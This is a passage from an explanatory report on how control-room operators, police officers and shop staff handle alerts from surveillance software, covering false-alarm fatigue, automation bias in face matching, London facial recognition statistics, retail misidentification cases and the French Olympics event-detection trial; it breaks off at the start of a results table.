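*The consequences of false alerts* (2019), a column in the South African security trade press, describes control rooms where the alarm system produced several alarms a second. Staff either switch such systems off or put them in a corner where they won't disturb anybody. At one site, the operator had to log every alarm even though they were false, which left him almost no time to watch the cameras. The column gives no figures for how common these problems are.

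Alarm fatigue is also hard to recognise from records. The officers who left almost a third of the alerts at the Cannes film festival unhandled may have stopped believing them or run out of time.

Hospital nurses also hear far too many alarms from bedside monitors, but findings about them may not carry over to surveillance operators. A nurse who arrives a minute late can still check the patient, while an operator who opens a camera a minute late may find that a flagged bag and its owner have gone.

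People tend to respond less to alarms after repeated false ones. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, and Shlomo Breznitz wrote a book about it in 1984. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) describes two 1995 experiments on how the effect depends on precision, the share of alarms that are correct. Getty and colleagues found that people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were correct, but slowly when only 25% were. Bliss and colleagues tested precisions of 25%, 50% and 75%. Most of their participants responded to about the same share of alarms as were correct, which is called probability matching. Only about 10% responded to all the alarms when most were correct, or to none when most were false.

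Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are correct is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell one alarm from another. Suppose 30% of alarms are correct. A person who ignores every alarm makes the right decision 70% of the time. A person who responds to a random 30% of them is right only 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7), because most of the responses go to false alarms and most of the real events get no response.

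That comparison treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Let p be the precision, M the harm from ignoring a real event and F the harm from responding to a false alert. Responding is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when p is greater than F / (M + F). If missing a person on a railway track is 100 times as bad as responding to a false alert, an operator should respond to every such alert if at least about 1% of them are correct. At the same precision, ignoring alerts about forgotten umbrellas could be reasonable. Alarm fatigue is dangerous mainly when operators who have learned to ignore trivial alerts start ignoring serious ones too.

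### When people can check, and when they can't

Control room operators can usually look at the video before deciding whether to act on an alert. In four experiments with 256 students, Manzey and colleagues tested how much this option matters.

The students worked in a simulated chemical plant. Containers passed a control point about six times a minute, and an alarm system marked each one as good or faulty. The students decided whether to send each container for rework while also doing mental arithmetic to order chemicals. They gained two points for a correct decision about a container and lost two for a wrong one. In every group, the alarm system caught 80% of the faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of the good ones. The researchers varied the share of faulty containers from 5% to 81%, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were correct, depending on the group.

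In the first experiment, nobody could check an alarm. In the others, students could open an image that always showed whether the container was faulty, but they had to stop their other work to do so.

| Experiment | Checking an alarm | Other tasks | When 10% of alarms were correct | When 90% were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Impossible | One | Ignored most | Responded to nearly all |
| 2 | About 8 seconds | One | Checked most | Accepted most unchecked |
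| 3 | About 14 seconds | One | Checked most | Half the group accepted nearly all unchecked |
| 4 | About 8 seconds | Two | Ignored most | Accepted most unchecked |

In the first experiment, 35 students received alarms that were correct half the time or less. Sixteen ignored more than 90% of the alarms, 16 responded to some, and three responded to nearly all. Ignoring the alarms was the best policy when 10% or 30% of them were correct, because the penalties were equal and the students could not tell real alarms from false ones.

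Students in experiment 2 checked almost all of their alarms even when 90% were false, although the researchers had expected them to keep ignoring such alarms. No student ignored more than 90% of them, and the students made the right decision on 98%. Checking left less time for the arithmetic, and students whose alarms were correct half the time or less completed about 19% fewer orders than similar groups in experiment 1.

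In experiment 3, each check took almost twice as long, but this changed little. Only three of the 60 students ignored more than 80% of their alarms. Adding a second task had a much larger effect. In experiment 4, students also had to open and close valves to change the plant's coolant, and those with 10% precision went back to ignoring most alarms. Those with 70% precision accepted most alarms without checking, although students with the same precision in experiment 2 had mostly checked. Checking was still the most common response among students whose alarms were correct 30% or 50% of the time.

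These results are a good reason to give operators a quick way to check alerts and enough time to use it. They are weaker evidence about opaque alerts, because conditions in the French trial were somewhere between those in the first two experiments. The French operators could open the camera, but this didn't always show what had triggered the alert, whereas the students' check always gave the right answer. Manzey and colleagues say it is still an open question how much uncertainty a check has to remove before people behave as they did in these experiments.

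An outline around the object could also change how operators react to mistakes. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response to imperfect collision warning systems*, describe false alarms as random activations that correspond to no threat and that the user can't interpret. An alert triggered by a puddle may seem just as random until an outline shows the operator the cause. Seeing the cause might slow the operator's loss of confidence in the alerts, but finding out would take a display experiment.

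### Alerts that are usually right

In experiment 2, students whose alarms were 90% correct made the right decision on 87% of alarms, compared with 98% for students whose alarms were 90% false. The group with mostly correct alarms could have reached 90% by accepting every alarm and nearly 100% by checking every one. Most of the time they accepted the alarm without checking, even though the check was quick and infallible.

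Ignoring an alarm with 10% precision carries the same one-in-ten risk of a mistake as accepting an alarm with 90% precision, and either mistake loses a student two points. Yet the students avoided the first risk and tolerated the second. Manzey and colleagues suggest that missing a fault in a chemical plant may have felt worse than reworking a good container. People may also find it more excusable to be wrong by following a machine than by ignoring it.

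This tolerance is a particular problem with identity alerts, because accepting a false one can lead police to stop the wrong person. It may explain why officers in the Western Australian trial reportedly approached everyone the system wrongly flagged, but the way the police counted incorrect alerts may also explain this. Face-matching experiments are a better test of whether an officer could have noticed the mistakes.

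Over-trust can also affect what people do when the software gives no alert. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues distinguish automation bias, which occurs when advice is wrong, from complacency, which shows when advice is missing. Automation bias could lead an officer to accept a false face alert, and complacency could lead an operator to miss a person with a gun whom the software failed to detect. They studied the first failure after people had repeatedly seen the automation work correctly. Other researchers, including Parasuraman and Manzey in 2010, also link complacency to long periods without a failure. After a hundred correct alerts, an operator has had no recent practice in spotting a wrong one.

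People can rely too much on an unreliable aid and too little on a reliable one. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, note that people may keep depending on an aid whose reliability has fallen below about 75%, even when they would do better to ignore it. McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking*, found that people underused a much better aid, which was sensitive enough to be right about 93% of the time at a neutral threshold and also indicated the certainty of its judgements. Their performance was close to that of the least efficient strategy McCarley modelled for combining their own judgements with the aid's. Pairs of people combined their judgements much more efficiently.

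### What false alerts do to the silences

The evidence so far mostly concerns compliance, which means acting when the system alerts. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler distinguish this from reliance, which means not acting when there is no alert. An operator who sends a guard after every intrusion alert shows high compliance, while one who never looks at a camera without an alert shows high reliance.

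Meyer's earlier work suggested that compliance and reliance depend on different kinds of error. False alerts should lower compliance, because they make an alert less informative. Missed events should lower reliance, because they make the absence of an alert less reassuring. On this view, if a system sends many false alerts but never misses an event, operators should be able to ignore it until the next alert.

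In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006; published as a journal article in 2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested how 32 students responded to alarms of differing reliability. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, and had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range. One group had no alarm, another had a perfect one, and the other two had alarms that were right on 60% of trials. One of these imperfect alarms caught every failure but also sounded on 32 of the 40 trials with no failure. The other never gave a false alarm but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

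The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect. Students with many false alarms responded more slowly to real ones, as Meyer's theory predicts, taking 1.69 seconds compared with 0.41 seconds for students with a perfect alarm. Students whose alarm missed some failures responded to it as fast as those with the perfect alarm.

The theory's predictions about reliance were less accurate. The false-alarm system never missed a failure, so students using it had no reason to watch the gauge while the alarm was silent. But their joystick control suffered during the silences too, which suggests they were watching the gauge anyway. They were also worse at detecting failures than students who had no alarm. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to distrust the whole system, including its silences. Frequent alarms may also have disrupted the joystick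 task by drawing attention away from it.

Other studies support Meyer. In the first chemical-plant experiment, students relied on the system's silences as long as these were nearly always correct, however many of its alarms were false. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) reports a laboratory experiment in which people adjusted separately to the accuracy of alarms and of silences. Differences between the experiments may partly explain the disagreement. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, the false-alarm system sounded on 72 of 80 trials, so its users had little experience of silence, and each group had only about eight students. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design their experiments to look for this cross-effect.

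In video surveillance, an operator who stops trusting that no alert means no event can't go back to watching a thousand cameras, but may still be able to glance at a few important ones. The chemical-plant students did something similar when they checked containers that the system had passed. When the system was right about 98% of the containers it passed, they checked hardly any of them. At 93%, they checked about 40%, but only about 9% with the extra task in experiment 4. The researchers had told the students how often the system missed faults. Surveillance operators seldom find out about missed events, so they may keep relying on the software because they have seen no evidence against it.

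### Is an aid below 70% reliability worse than none?

Designers often want a minimum accuracy for an aid, and many cite about 70%, a figure from a 2007 analysis by Wickens and Dixon. They collected experiments that compared people working with and without an imperfect aid, then looked for the reliability below which the aid made performance worse. Reliability here means the share of all cases the aid classifies correctly, including those where it correctly gives no alert.

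Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, redid the analysis more formally for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which was deciding whether to give air traffic controllers more alerts about possible conflicts between aircraft. Across 12 studies, they measured how much each aid helped or harmed performance. On average, the benefit disappeared at a reliability of 65%, close to the original estimate. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%, so the cut-off is very uncertain.

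A more basic difficulty is deciding which non-alerts to count towards a system's reliability. Rein and colleagues found that the aircraft alert system's reliability was above the upper end of that interval when they counted every pair of aircraft for which it had correctly given no alert, and below the lower end when they counted none. Video surveillance has the same problem in an extreme form. The detector in the earlier example of a million clips a day is 99.9% reliable if every correct non-alert counts, but only about 0.9% reliable if none do. It would easily pass the 70% rule by the first measure and fail it by the second.

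Rein and colleagues found no statistically reliable relationship between an aid's precision and its benefit, which weakens the case for setting a minimum precision. Dixon and colleagues' results also show why a single figure for reliability isn't enough. Both of their imperfect alarms were right on 60% of trials, but the one that gave false alarms made people worse at detecting failures than having no alarm, while the one that missed failures made no significant difference.

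The comparison with no aid also means something different in a control room, because Wickens and Dixon included only experiments in which people had all the raw information and could do the task themselves. Without alerts, nobody would be watching most surveillance cameras. An aid that fails the 70% test could still find events that operators would otherwise never see, but it could also waste so much of their time that they miss more on the cameras they do watch. The useful measure is how many events the whole control room catches with and without the software.

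### Why training alone does little

Teaching operators how accurate their system is may not prevent these two failures, because the students in these experiments knew this and still made the same mistakes. In the chemical-plant studies, each student practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer after every wrong decision. Most could then estimate the system's error rates quite well, and the researchers also gave them the true figures. In experiment 1, many still responded to some of the alarms, although most were false and ignoring them all would have scored better. Dixon and colleagues' students knew which kind of error to expect and saw after every trial whether they had been right, but still seem to have watched the gauge when they didn't need to.

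Schuler found that people who were told how likely alarms were to be correct adjusted their behaviour only slightly faster than people who were not told. In another of Schuler's experiments, people moved towards the theoretically best strategy as they gained experience and received feedback on each decision. They also sacrificed some accuracy in detecting threats to give more attention to a second task. This choice was reasonable in the experiment, and better training wouldn't necessarily change it.

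Knowing the overall error rate also doesn't help an operator much in judging a particular alert. An operator who learns that 92% of bag alerts are useless still has to find the other 8%, and no course can teach them what triggered the alert on their screen.

Control rooms also give operators much less feedback than laboratories do. An operator who wrongly dismisses a genuine alert may never find out, and one who spends a long time checking a harmless bag may feel the effort was wasted. Training is probably more useful if operators practise on recorded alerts with known outcomes, including a few convincing mistakes by the software. Workload would still limit the benefit. The students in experiment 4 had the same practice and information as those in experiment 2, but a single additional task changed how they behaved.

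### From students to control rooms

The experiments on checking used students, who made 100 decisions in about 13 minutes. Surveillance shifts are much longer and often much duller. Hodgetts and colleagues describe rotas of four 12-hour day shifts, two days off, and then four 12-hour night shifts. They also cite a British campus where staff monitored 11 cameras around the clock for three weeks without detecting an incident, and used newspapers and crosswords to cope with the boredom. Tired or bored operators may check less than the students did, although they could also welcome an alert as an interruption.

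Precision was also higher in the laboratory than it often is in practice. Even in the student group with the least precise alarms, one alarm in ten was correct, whereas about one abandoned-object alert in 100 was relevant at RATP. Manzey and colleagues' results can't show whether people would keep checking alerts that were so rarely relevant, even if they had plenty of time.

Those results also can't show how good the checks would be, since the students' image always revealed the answer. Hodgetts and colleagues review evidence that people searching a scene are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, including in tasks based on airport X-ray screening. An operator who has opened 99 useless alerts may open the hundredth and still overlook the person on the track, and a log would record that alert as checked.

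Some differences could make operators more careful than students. A student risked two points, while an operator who ignores an intrusion may face an inquiry into someone's death. Managers can also require a response to every alert. Manzey and colleagues recommend clear orders of this kind where staff can't check alarms and a missed event would be much worse than a false alarm. Sending a team across a station also takes far more effort than the mouse click students used to respond, so the experiments may exaggerate how readily people accept an alert unchecked.

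Evidence from professionals is more limited. Dixon and Wickens had pilots fly a simulated drone while an alarm monitored its gauges, and false alarms appeared to lower both compliance and reliance, as they later did with students. But the pilots encountered only a few alarm errors of each kind, so the statistical evidence was weak. According to Manzey and colleagues, researchers still disagree about how much the cry-wolf effect matters in different fields. Manzey and colleagues' four experiments on access to information for checking alarms have the clearest lessons for surveillance, but all four used students as participants and none used video.

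The finding about workload is probably the most likely to hold in a control room, since Manzey and colleagues cite several other studies in which busier people ignored more false alarms or accepted more advice from moderately reliable aids. It also suggests where each failure might occur. RATP's alert operators, who checked alerts in a separate room, were more like the students in experiment 2, while a lone officer facing thousands of alerts during a film festival was closer to those in experiment 4.

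## How well can people check an alert that names a person?

An officer checking a live facial recognition alert has to compare the face from the street camera with the one from the watchlist, sometimes with a similarity score beside them. People often get this comparison wrong when they don't know either person. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, report an average error rate of 20% to 30% in standard tests, even in favourable laboratory conditions.

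Most people can recognise a friend in a blurred photograph because they have seen the friend's face from many angles and in many kinds of light. With a stranger, they have only two pictures and have to work out whether a difference around the jaw comes from the person or the lens. This is harder when the custody photograph is old or the street camera catches somebody looking down. People also make mistakes with good, recent photographs. In an early experiment by Bruce and colleagues, people had to say whether a man appeared among ten others in a photo line-up and, if so, which one he was. They were wrong 30% of the time, although the photographs of him were taken only minutes apart.

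People are also more likely to miss that two faces belong to different people when such mismatches are rare. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed a quarter of the mismatches when these made up half of all pairs, and nearly half of the mismatches when these made up a tenth. False alerts from police systems can be much rarer than one in ten.

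### Experience doesn't guarantee accuracy

In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested staff of the Australian Passport Office, who compare faces for a living and use face recognition software to catch people applying for a second passport under another name. For each applicant's photograph, commercial software searched more than a million passport images and returned the eight most similar. Participants had to decide whether the applicant was among the eight and, if so, which face was theirs. The researchers had put an older photograph of the applicant into half of the lists.

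In the first experiment, 36 students got 45% of the lists right for adult applicants and 39% for children, whose faces had changed more. The second experiment added two groups of passport staff and allowed 18 seconds for each list.

| Group | People | Lists answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who checked lists among other duties | 24 | 48.1% |
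| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Answering "not there" every time would have scored 50%, slightly more than the first two groups scored, but would never have caught a fraud. Choosing randomly among the nine possible answers would have scored about 11%, so these participants were not just guessing at random.

The passport staff checked about 60 such lists a day at work, and some had done the job for decades, but neither the practice nor the length of service measurably affected their scores. Scores did vary with individual ability, ranging from 20% to 85% among the passport officers.

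The examiners did better mainly because they picked the wrong person less often. When the applicant was in the list, they missed the match about as often as everyone else. A police force that used such examiners might therefore stop fewer people by mistake without finding more wanted people. White and colleagues tested only seven examiners and couldn't tell whether training, feedback from colleagues or natural ability explained the result.

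The task was also harder than checking a police alert in some ways. It involved comparing one face with eight, while an officer compares a single pair, and the passport photographs of each adult were taken about ten years apart. The error rates may therefore not apply to police alerts, but the finding about experience probably does. Mueller and colleagues list studies in which notaries and supermarket cashiers were no better than untrained people. They cite one exception, in which German passport officers did better than novices, but the longest-serving officers did worse than newer ones.

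### What the software's answer does to the officer's

The passport staff knew that most faces on a list must be wrong, whereas an officer with an alert sees two faces that the software has already matched. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, measured how such a match affects a person's judgement. They asked 376 volunteers how sure they were that each of 12 pairs of faces showed the same person, and later excluded 33 who had misjudged pairs of celebrities.

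Some volunteers saw only the faces. Others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which the researchers said came from a computer or from another human. For each pair of faces, half of these volunteers saw one label and the rest saw the opposite label, so the labels gave no real help.

| Label | Matching pairs judged the same | Mismatched pairs judged the same |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% |
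| "Same person" | 72% | 25% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% |

The label might have distracted people from the faces, or it might have changed how much resemblance they required before saying "same". Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such decisions, can distinguish these explanations. H is the share of matching pairs that people judge to be the same, and F is the share of mismatched pairs that they judge to be the same. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve.

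sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Sensitivity measures how well people tell matches from mismatches, and the criterion measures how much resemblance they require. Sensitivity was 1.24 with the "same" label and 1.38 with the "different" label, a difference within the margin of error. The criterion differed clearly, at 0.05 with the "same" label and 0.27 with the "different" label. People seem to have examined the faces equally well in both cases, but to have accepted a weaker resemblance when the label indicated a match.

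An officer checking an alert only sees the "same person" label, so the closest comparison in the table is 25% with that label against 19% with no label. This comparison is less reliable than the one between the two labels, which the researchers tested directly. Labels from a supposed human had almost exactly the same effect as labels from a supposed computer, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people than computers.

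Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, also found that people were generally less accurate when the label was wrong than when it left the question open. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that the software influenced people's decisions more when masks covered part of the face, which suggests that people rely on the software more when they can see less.

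The labels in Howard and colleagues' experiment were practically random, which is unrealistic for commercial software. Hua and colleagues used a more realistic aid. They showed 129 people 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. The participants gave a first answer, saw a simulated system's answer and then gave a final one. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

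The system's answers raised average accuracy from 65% to 79%, and helped most when people had seen the faces for only two seconds. But participants would have scored 92.3% by copying the system every time. On the few pairs that the system got wrong, its answers reduced their accuracy by 31% of its starting level after the ten-second view and by about 45% after the shorter ones, although the effect of viewing time was not statistically significant. People who had only guessed at first switched to the system's wrong answer on a third of these pairs, compared with 7% for people who had been certain.

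So the participants overruled the system when it was right and followed it when it was wrong. This is a poor result for a human check, but two features of the experiment may have made it look worse than it would be in a police van. The faces disappeared before the system gave its answer, so participants could not look again. The system also made only six errors, three false matches and three missed matches.

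Mueller and colleagues tested people with a system that made no errors. Only 16 of the 160 pairs were mismatches, and the researchers told participants that the system had been over 99.9% accurate in earlier tests. One group of 54 saw the system's similarity score for each pair, and another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". Accuracy improved equally in both groups, but nobody in either group reached 100%, which they could have done by always agreeing with the system.

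The score did change how people used the advice. Those who saw it became more confident when the score was far from the threshold and changed their minds less when it was close. Those who saw only the verdict became more confident by about the same amount whatever the score, and were more inclined to say "match" overall. This is a decent argument for showing officers the score, but it doesn't prove that the score would help them catch a false alert, because the software in this experiment never produced one.

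Mueller and colleagues found that people who matched faces well unaided achieved a larger share of their possible improvement when they used the software. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, a 2024 study by Carragher and colleagues, similarly found that people who did very well with a system's help tended to be good at face matching without it. Participants in that study also trusted automation more after using the system than before.

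### Stricter thresholds leave the lookalikes

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) ran a better test of the human check in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, using mistakes made by four commercial algorithms. Each algorithm compared photographs of about 2,000 people, and the researchers picked pairs of different people that it had given high scores. They sorted these pairs by the strictest threshold each would have passed. The loosest band held pairs that would pass a threshold set to let through one in 1,000 pairs of strangers, but not one set to let through one in 10,000. The strictest band ran from one in 100,000 to one in a million.

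The researchers then gave 801 untrained people 12 pairs each, nine of them the software's mistakes and three true matches. Participants did not see the software's verdict, so the test measured whether they could spot its mistakes without pressure to agree. They caught some of the mistakes, but fewer in the stricter bands. They also did better with some algorithms' mistakes than with others', although the four algorithms were about equally accurate.

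This is probably because a strict threshold removes the false matches between people who don't look very alike, which a person could have caught anyway, and leaves the lookalikes. A strict threshold can still be better overall. Suppose a loose threshold produces 100 false alerts and officers catch 80 of them, while a strict one produces two and they catch one. The officers catch a smaller share with the strict threshold, but they stop one innocent person instead of 20. However, multiplying the software's low error rate by a human error rate measured on easy pairs would understate the combined error rate.

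Edakoth and colleagues chose the highest-scoring pairs in each band, so people would probably do better on typical mistakes. But they also used clear, passport-style photographs and set no time limit, which would make the task easier than it is on a street.

Searches of large databases show the same pattern. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) describes work by Clothier and colleagues in which more accurate algorithms made the examiner's task harder because they returned more convincing wrong faces. Longer candidate lists also made examiners less accurate. In the case of Robert Williams, whom Michigan police wrongly arrested, the examiner had 243 candidates and selected the one the software ranked ninth.

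### Live facial recognition in London

Officers had many more false alerts to catch in the Metropolitan Police's early trials. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the trials and published an independent report in 2019. Of the 42 alerts the researchers could assess, officers judged 26 credible enough to act on. They lost four of the people flagged in the crowd and stopped the other 22. The software had identified eight of those 22 correctly and 14 incorrectly.

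The officers' checks did some good. Officers rejected 16 alerts, and the share known to be correct rose from 19% of all alerts to 36% of the people stopped. Nearly two in three of those stops were still mistakes. Nobody spoke to the people flagged in the rejected alerts, so some of them may have been on the watchlist too.

Fussey, Davies and Innes looked at this discretion more closely in a 2021 article in the *British Journal of Criminology*. They called the technology "assisted" facial recognition because officers still have to interpret each alert and decide whether to act on it. In their account, alerts also influence officers by giving them a reason to suspect somebody they would otherwise have let walk past. Computer Weekly's *Met claims success for permanent facial recognition in Croydon* (2026) mentions a growing body of research suggesting that this change in what officers find suspicious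 undermines the human check. A plausible explanation, based on the experiments on labels, is that an officer who already has a reason for suspicion may accept a weaker resemblance.

The force's recent figures are far better. Its September 2025 annual report recorded 2,077 alerts and classified ten, about one in 200, as false, according to Eurasia Review's *When AI Cameras Invent A Journey Nobody Took*. Officers approached six people after these false alerts and arrested none. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* instead reports eight false identifications and four people checked, but does not make clear what period these figures cover.

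The share of correct alerts improved mostly because of the software or whoever set its threshold. The figures are much weaker evidence that officers check alerts well. If officers approached six of the ten people the software wrongly flagged, comparing the two faces prevented at most four mistaken approaches. In Western Australia, officers reportedly approached all nine people who were wrongly flagged. These numbers are too small to give a reliable rate, but they are roughly what one would expect if the few remaining false alerts involve people who really look like someone on the list.

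A rough calculation suggests how alike they might be. The ten false alerts came from about three million faces. If each watchlist had held only 1,000 people, the software would have made about three billion comparisons and given one false alert per 300 million. Edakoth and colleagues' strictest band stopped at one in a million. Some of the London mistakes may have come from blurred or badly lit pictures instead of a close resemblance, but poor pictures also make the officer's job harder.

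Police detained Shaun Thompson, a youth worker, outside London Bridge station in 2024 after facial recognition cameras wrongly identified him as a wanted man. LBC's *‘Incredible’ pilot of fixed facial recognition cameras leads to arrest of woman* (2026) reports that he had been mistaken for his brother, who was on bail at the time. An officer comparing photographs of two brothers who look alike could easily make the same mistake as the software. Asking for a name or a document would be a better check, but the police have to stop the person first.

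From October 2025 to March 2026, the Met Police tried fixed live facial recognition cameras on lampposts and buildings in Croydon. Officers monitored the cameras remotely, and the cameras ran only during operations with officers present. In 24 operations, more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. The force recorded one false alert, which led to no arrest. If every arrest followed a separate correct alert, at most about one alert in 174 was false.

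The force argues that the cameras find dangerous people quickly. It made an arrest every 35 minutes on average, and in the first months it found wanted people in less than half the time the vans took. Those arrested included suspects in rape and kidnap cases, and a woman who had been wanted for more than 20 years. These arrests are fairly strong evidence that the cameras can find people on a watchlist. The force also points to a 10.5% fall in local crime compared with the same period a year earlier, but this is weaker evidence because many other things could have changed in Croydon within a year.

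Critics mostly accept that the system finds wanted people. Their main complaint is that police scan everybody else to do it. A very low false alert rate does not address this complaint, and neither would a better human check. The campaign group Big Brother Watch says police should use the cameras only in the most serious cases. In Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026), it accuses police of "rushing ahead" under their own rules before Parliament has legislated. Thompson and the group lost a High Court challenge in April 2026 and said they would appeal.

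Worry about mistakes is still reasonable, because the published figures don't measure how well officers check alerts. A single false alert in Croydon can't show whether the officers who monitor the cameras remotely spot mistakes well. The force could find out by slipping pairs of lookalikes into a training exercise and counting how many its officers accept as matches.

### When shop staff act on a face

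In a shop, a manager can accept a correct alert and still accuse the wrong person, because the manager may read the alert on a phone several minutes later and then go looking for the customer. In the police figures, by contrast, the person officers stop is normally the one who set off the alert.

According to Eurasia Review, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged in a 2023 complaint that staff at Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, had stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false facial recognition match. The commission also alleged that the company had put poor-quality images on its watchlist, failed to test the software's accuracy and trained its staff inadequately. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built from them.

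If the FTC was right, the software made errors and the staff failed to catch them. It would be unfair to blame the shop assistants, because the company had given them alerts from an untested system with little indication of how often it was wrong. The case ended in a settlement, so no court tested the allegations.

During a 2024 trial in 25 stores, the New Zealand supermarket company Foodstuffs North Island required two trained employees to confirm each match before anyone acted on it. The software sent 1,742 alerts. Staff confirmed 1,208 of them and rejected the rest, almost a third. The country's Privacy Commissioner concluded in 2025 that the trial had complied with privacy law.

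The check still failed at least once. Staff at a supermarket in Rotorua wrongly took a customer, Te Ani Solomon, for a woman banned from the store and told her to leave. The company called it human error, which means staff failed to verify her identity, whatever the software had contributed.

A second checker helps less than one might expect, because the same lookalike tends to fool both people. If two employees each accepted a quarter of false matches and their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept only about 6%. Howard and colleagues cite research by Dowsett and Burton in which pairs of people matched faces better than individuals, but no better than the stronger member of the pair, and worse than if their errors had been independent. The check is probably weaker still if the second employee already knows the first one's decision, because Howard and colleagues' volunteers followed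 a human's label as readily as a computer's. The EU's rule that two people must confirm some identifications could have the same weakness.

In the most recent British case, the companies say the alert was correct. On 6 August 2026, Matt Arnold, a comedy promoter, had scanned his shopping and loyalty card at a Sainsbury's in East Dulwich, south London, and was waiting for someone to approve the alcohol. Two managers told him they could not serve him because of an incident earlier that week, and they tried to escort him out. Sainsbury's apologised the next day and switched the system off at that store while it investigated and retrained staff.

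Facewatch, which supplies the system, said that its software had correctly identified somebody else and that staff had approached the wrong man. Sainsbury's also blamed its staff. On this account, the mistake happened when staff tried to match a correct alert to a customer in the shop. IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's Facial Recognition Failure* reports that alerts can stay on staff devices for up to an hour. By then, the person who triggered the alert may have left, and another customer of roughly the same age and build may be in the shop.

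Arnold says that, as he left, he saw his own face ringed in red on an overhead monitor, which doesn't easily fit this account. The ring could mean that the system had flagged him after all, or it might have had nothing to do with the alert, for instance if the screen marks every face it detects. Sainsbury's and Facewatch both have an interest in blaming an employee instead of the product, and no independent investigator has published a finding. Handover is the best-supported explanation so far, but the alert record would settle the question.

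Something similar had happened at another Sainsbury's in January. Staff surrounded Warren Rajah in an aisle and made him leave, although a different shopper had triggered the alert, Paul reports in *Sainsbury’s apologises after kicking innocent man out of supermarket*. Facewatch confirmed that Rajah was not on its database. This is stronger evidence of a handover failure than in Arnold's case, although it again comes from the supplier.

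Facewatch advertises an accuracy of 99.98%. IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's AI Facial Recognition Flags Innocent Shopper as Shoplifter* explains that this figure covers two algorithms and a human check before the alert goes out, but not what happens after it reaches a shop worker's device. Facewatch sent 297,433 alerts to British retailers between January and June. If 0.02% of those were wrong, about 60 alerts would have been false. The company says that 0.02% is not a true misidentification rate, because further checks remove such cases, so the real number could be lower. Neither number would include the alerts in Arnold's and Rajah's cases, which the companies say were correct.

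Sainsbury's says that a trained manager reviews every alert before anyone acts. That review may work well for checking whether the face on the camera matches the face on the watchlist. The manager then has to match a picture on a phone to a stranger in the shop, which is another comparison of unfamiliar faces, this time without the software. Arnold's behaviour should also have raised doubts because, as he pointed out, a shoplifter doesn't usually scan a whole trolley of shopping and then a loyalty card. Sainsbury's logs the misidentifications that people report, so a misidentified customer who leaves without complaining would not appear in that log.

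## What have deployments of event and gun detection shown?

Event detection software has worked best at finding people in places where they shouldn't be, and worst at recognising fires and falls. Its alerts seldom led anyone to intervene, even when most of them were correct. Much of the evidence comes from the French trial around the Paris Olympics, in which four organisations chose from the same list of events and an official committee compared their results.

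### How France set up its trial

A May 2023 law allowed the trial, which was due to end on 31 March 2025. The software could look for eight things: abandoned objects, weapons, people or vehicles going the wrong way, people or vehicles in forbidden zones, people on the ground after a fall, crowd movements, overcrowding and fires. According to the Comité d'évaluation, the list came from a risk analysis for the Games. The law ruled out facial recognition and let organisations use the software only to protect sports, leisure and cultural events that were especially exposed to terrorism or serious violence.

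The interior ministry bought the software for all the organisations taking part. It had five competing products tested on specially made footage, then scored them 60% on technical quality and 40% on price. It split the contract into four lots to compare several suppliers, but this didn't work very well. Wintics won the lots for public transport and the Paris region, where nearly all the testing took place. Videtics supplied Cannes. Chapvision won another lot, but no organisation in its area took part.

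| Organisation | Supplier | Most cameras at once | What it looked for | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris police | Wintics | About 190 | Forbidden zones, wrong way, overcrowding, crowd movements, fires | €222,000 |
| SNCF | Wintics | 300 | Forbidden zones, abandoned objects, overcrowding, crowd movements | €238,000 |
| RATP | Wintics | 300 | The same four as SNCF | €385,000 |
| Cannes | Videtics | 17 | All eight | €41,000 |

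The costs are the amounts the ministry had committed under the contract by January 2025. Between April and December 2024, the four organisations used the software at 33 events, from a Black Eyed Peas concert to the Christmas markets. The committee reported in January, so its results don't cover the last three months.

### Many correct alerts, few interventions

In the table below, "correct" means technically correct, not necessarily useful. The organisations counted over different periods and defined "action" differently, so the last column is only a rough guide.

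| Organisation and period | Type of alert | Alerts | Correct | Action |
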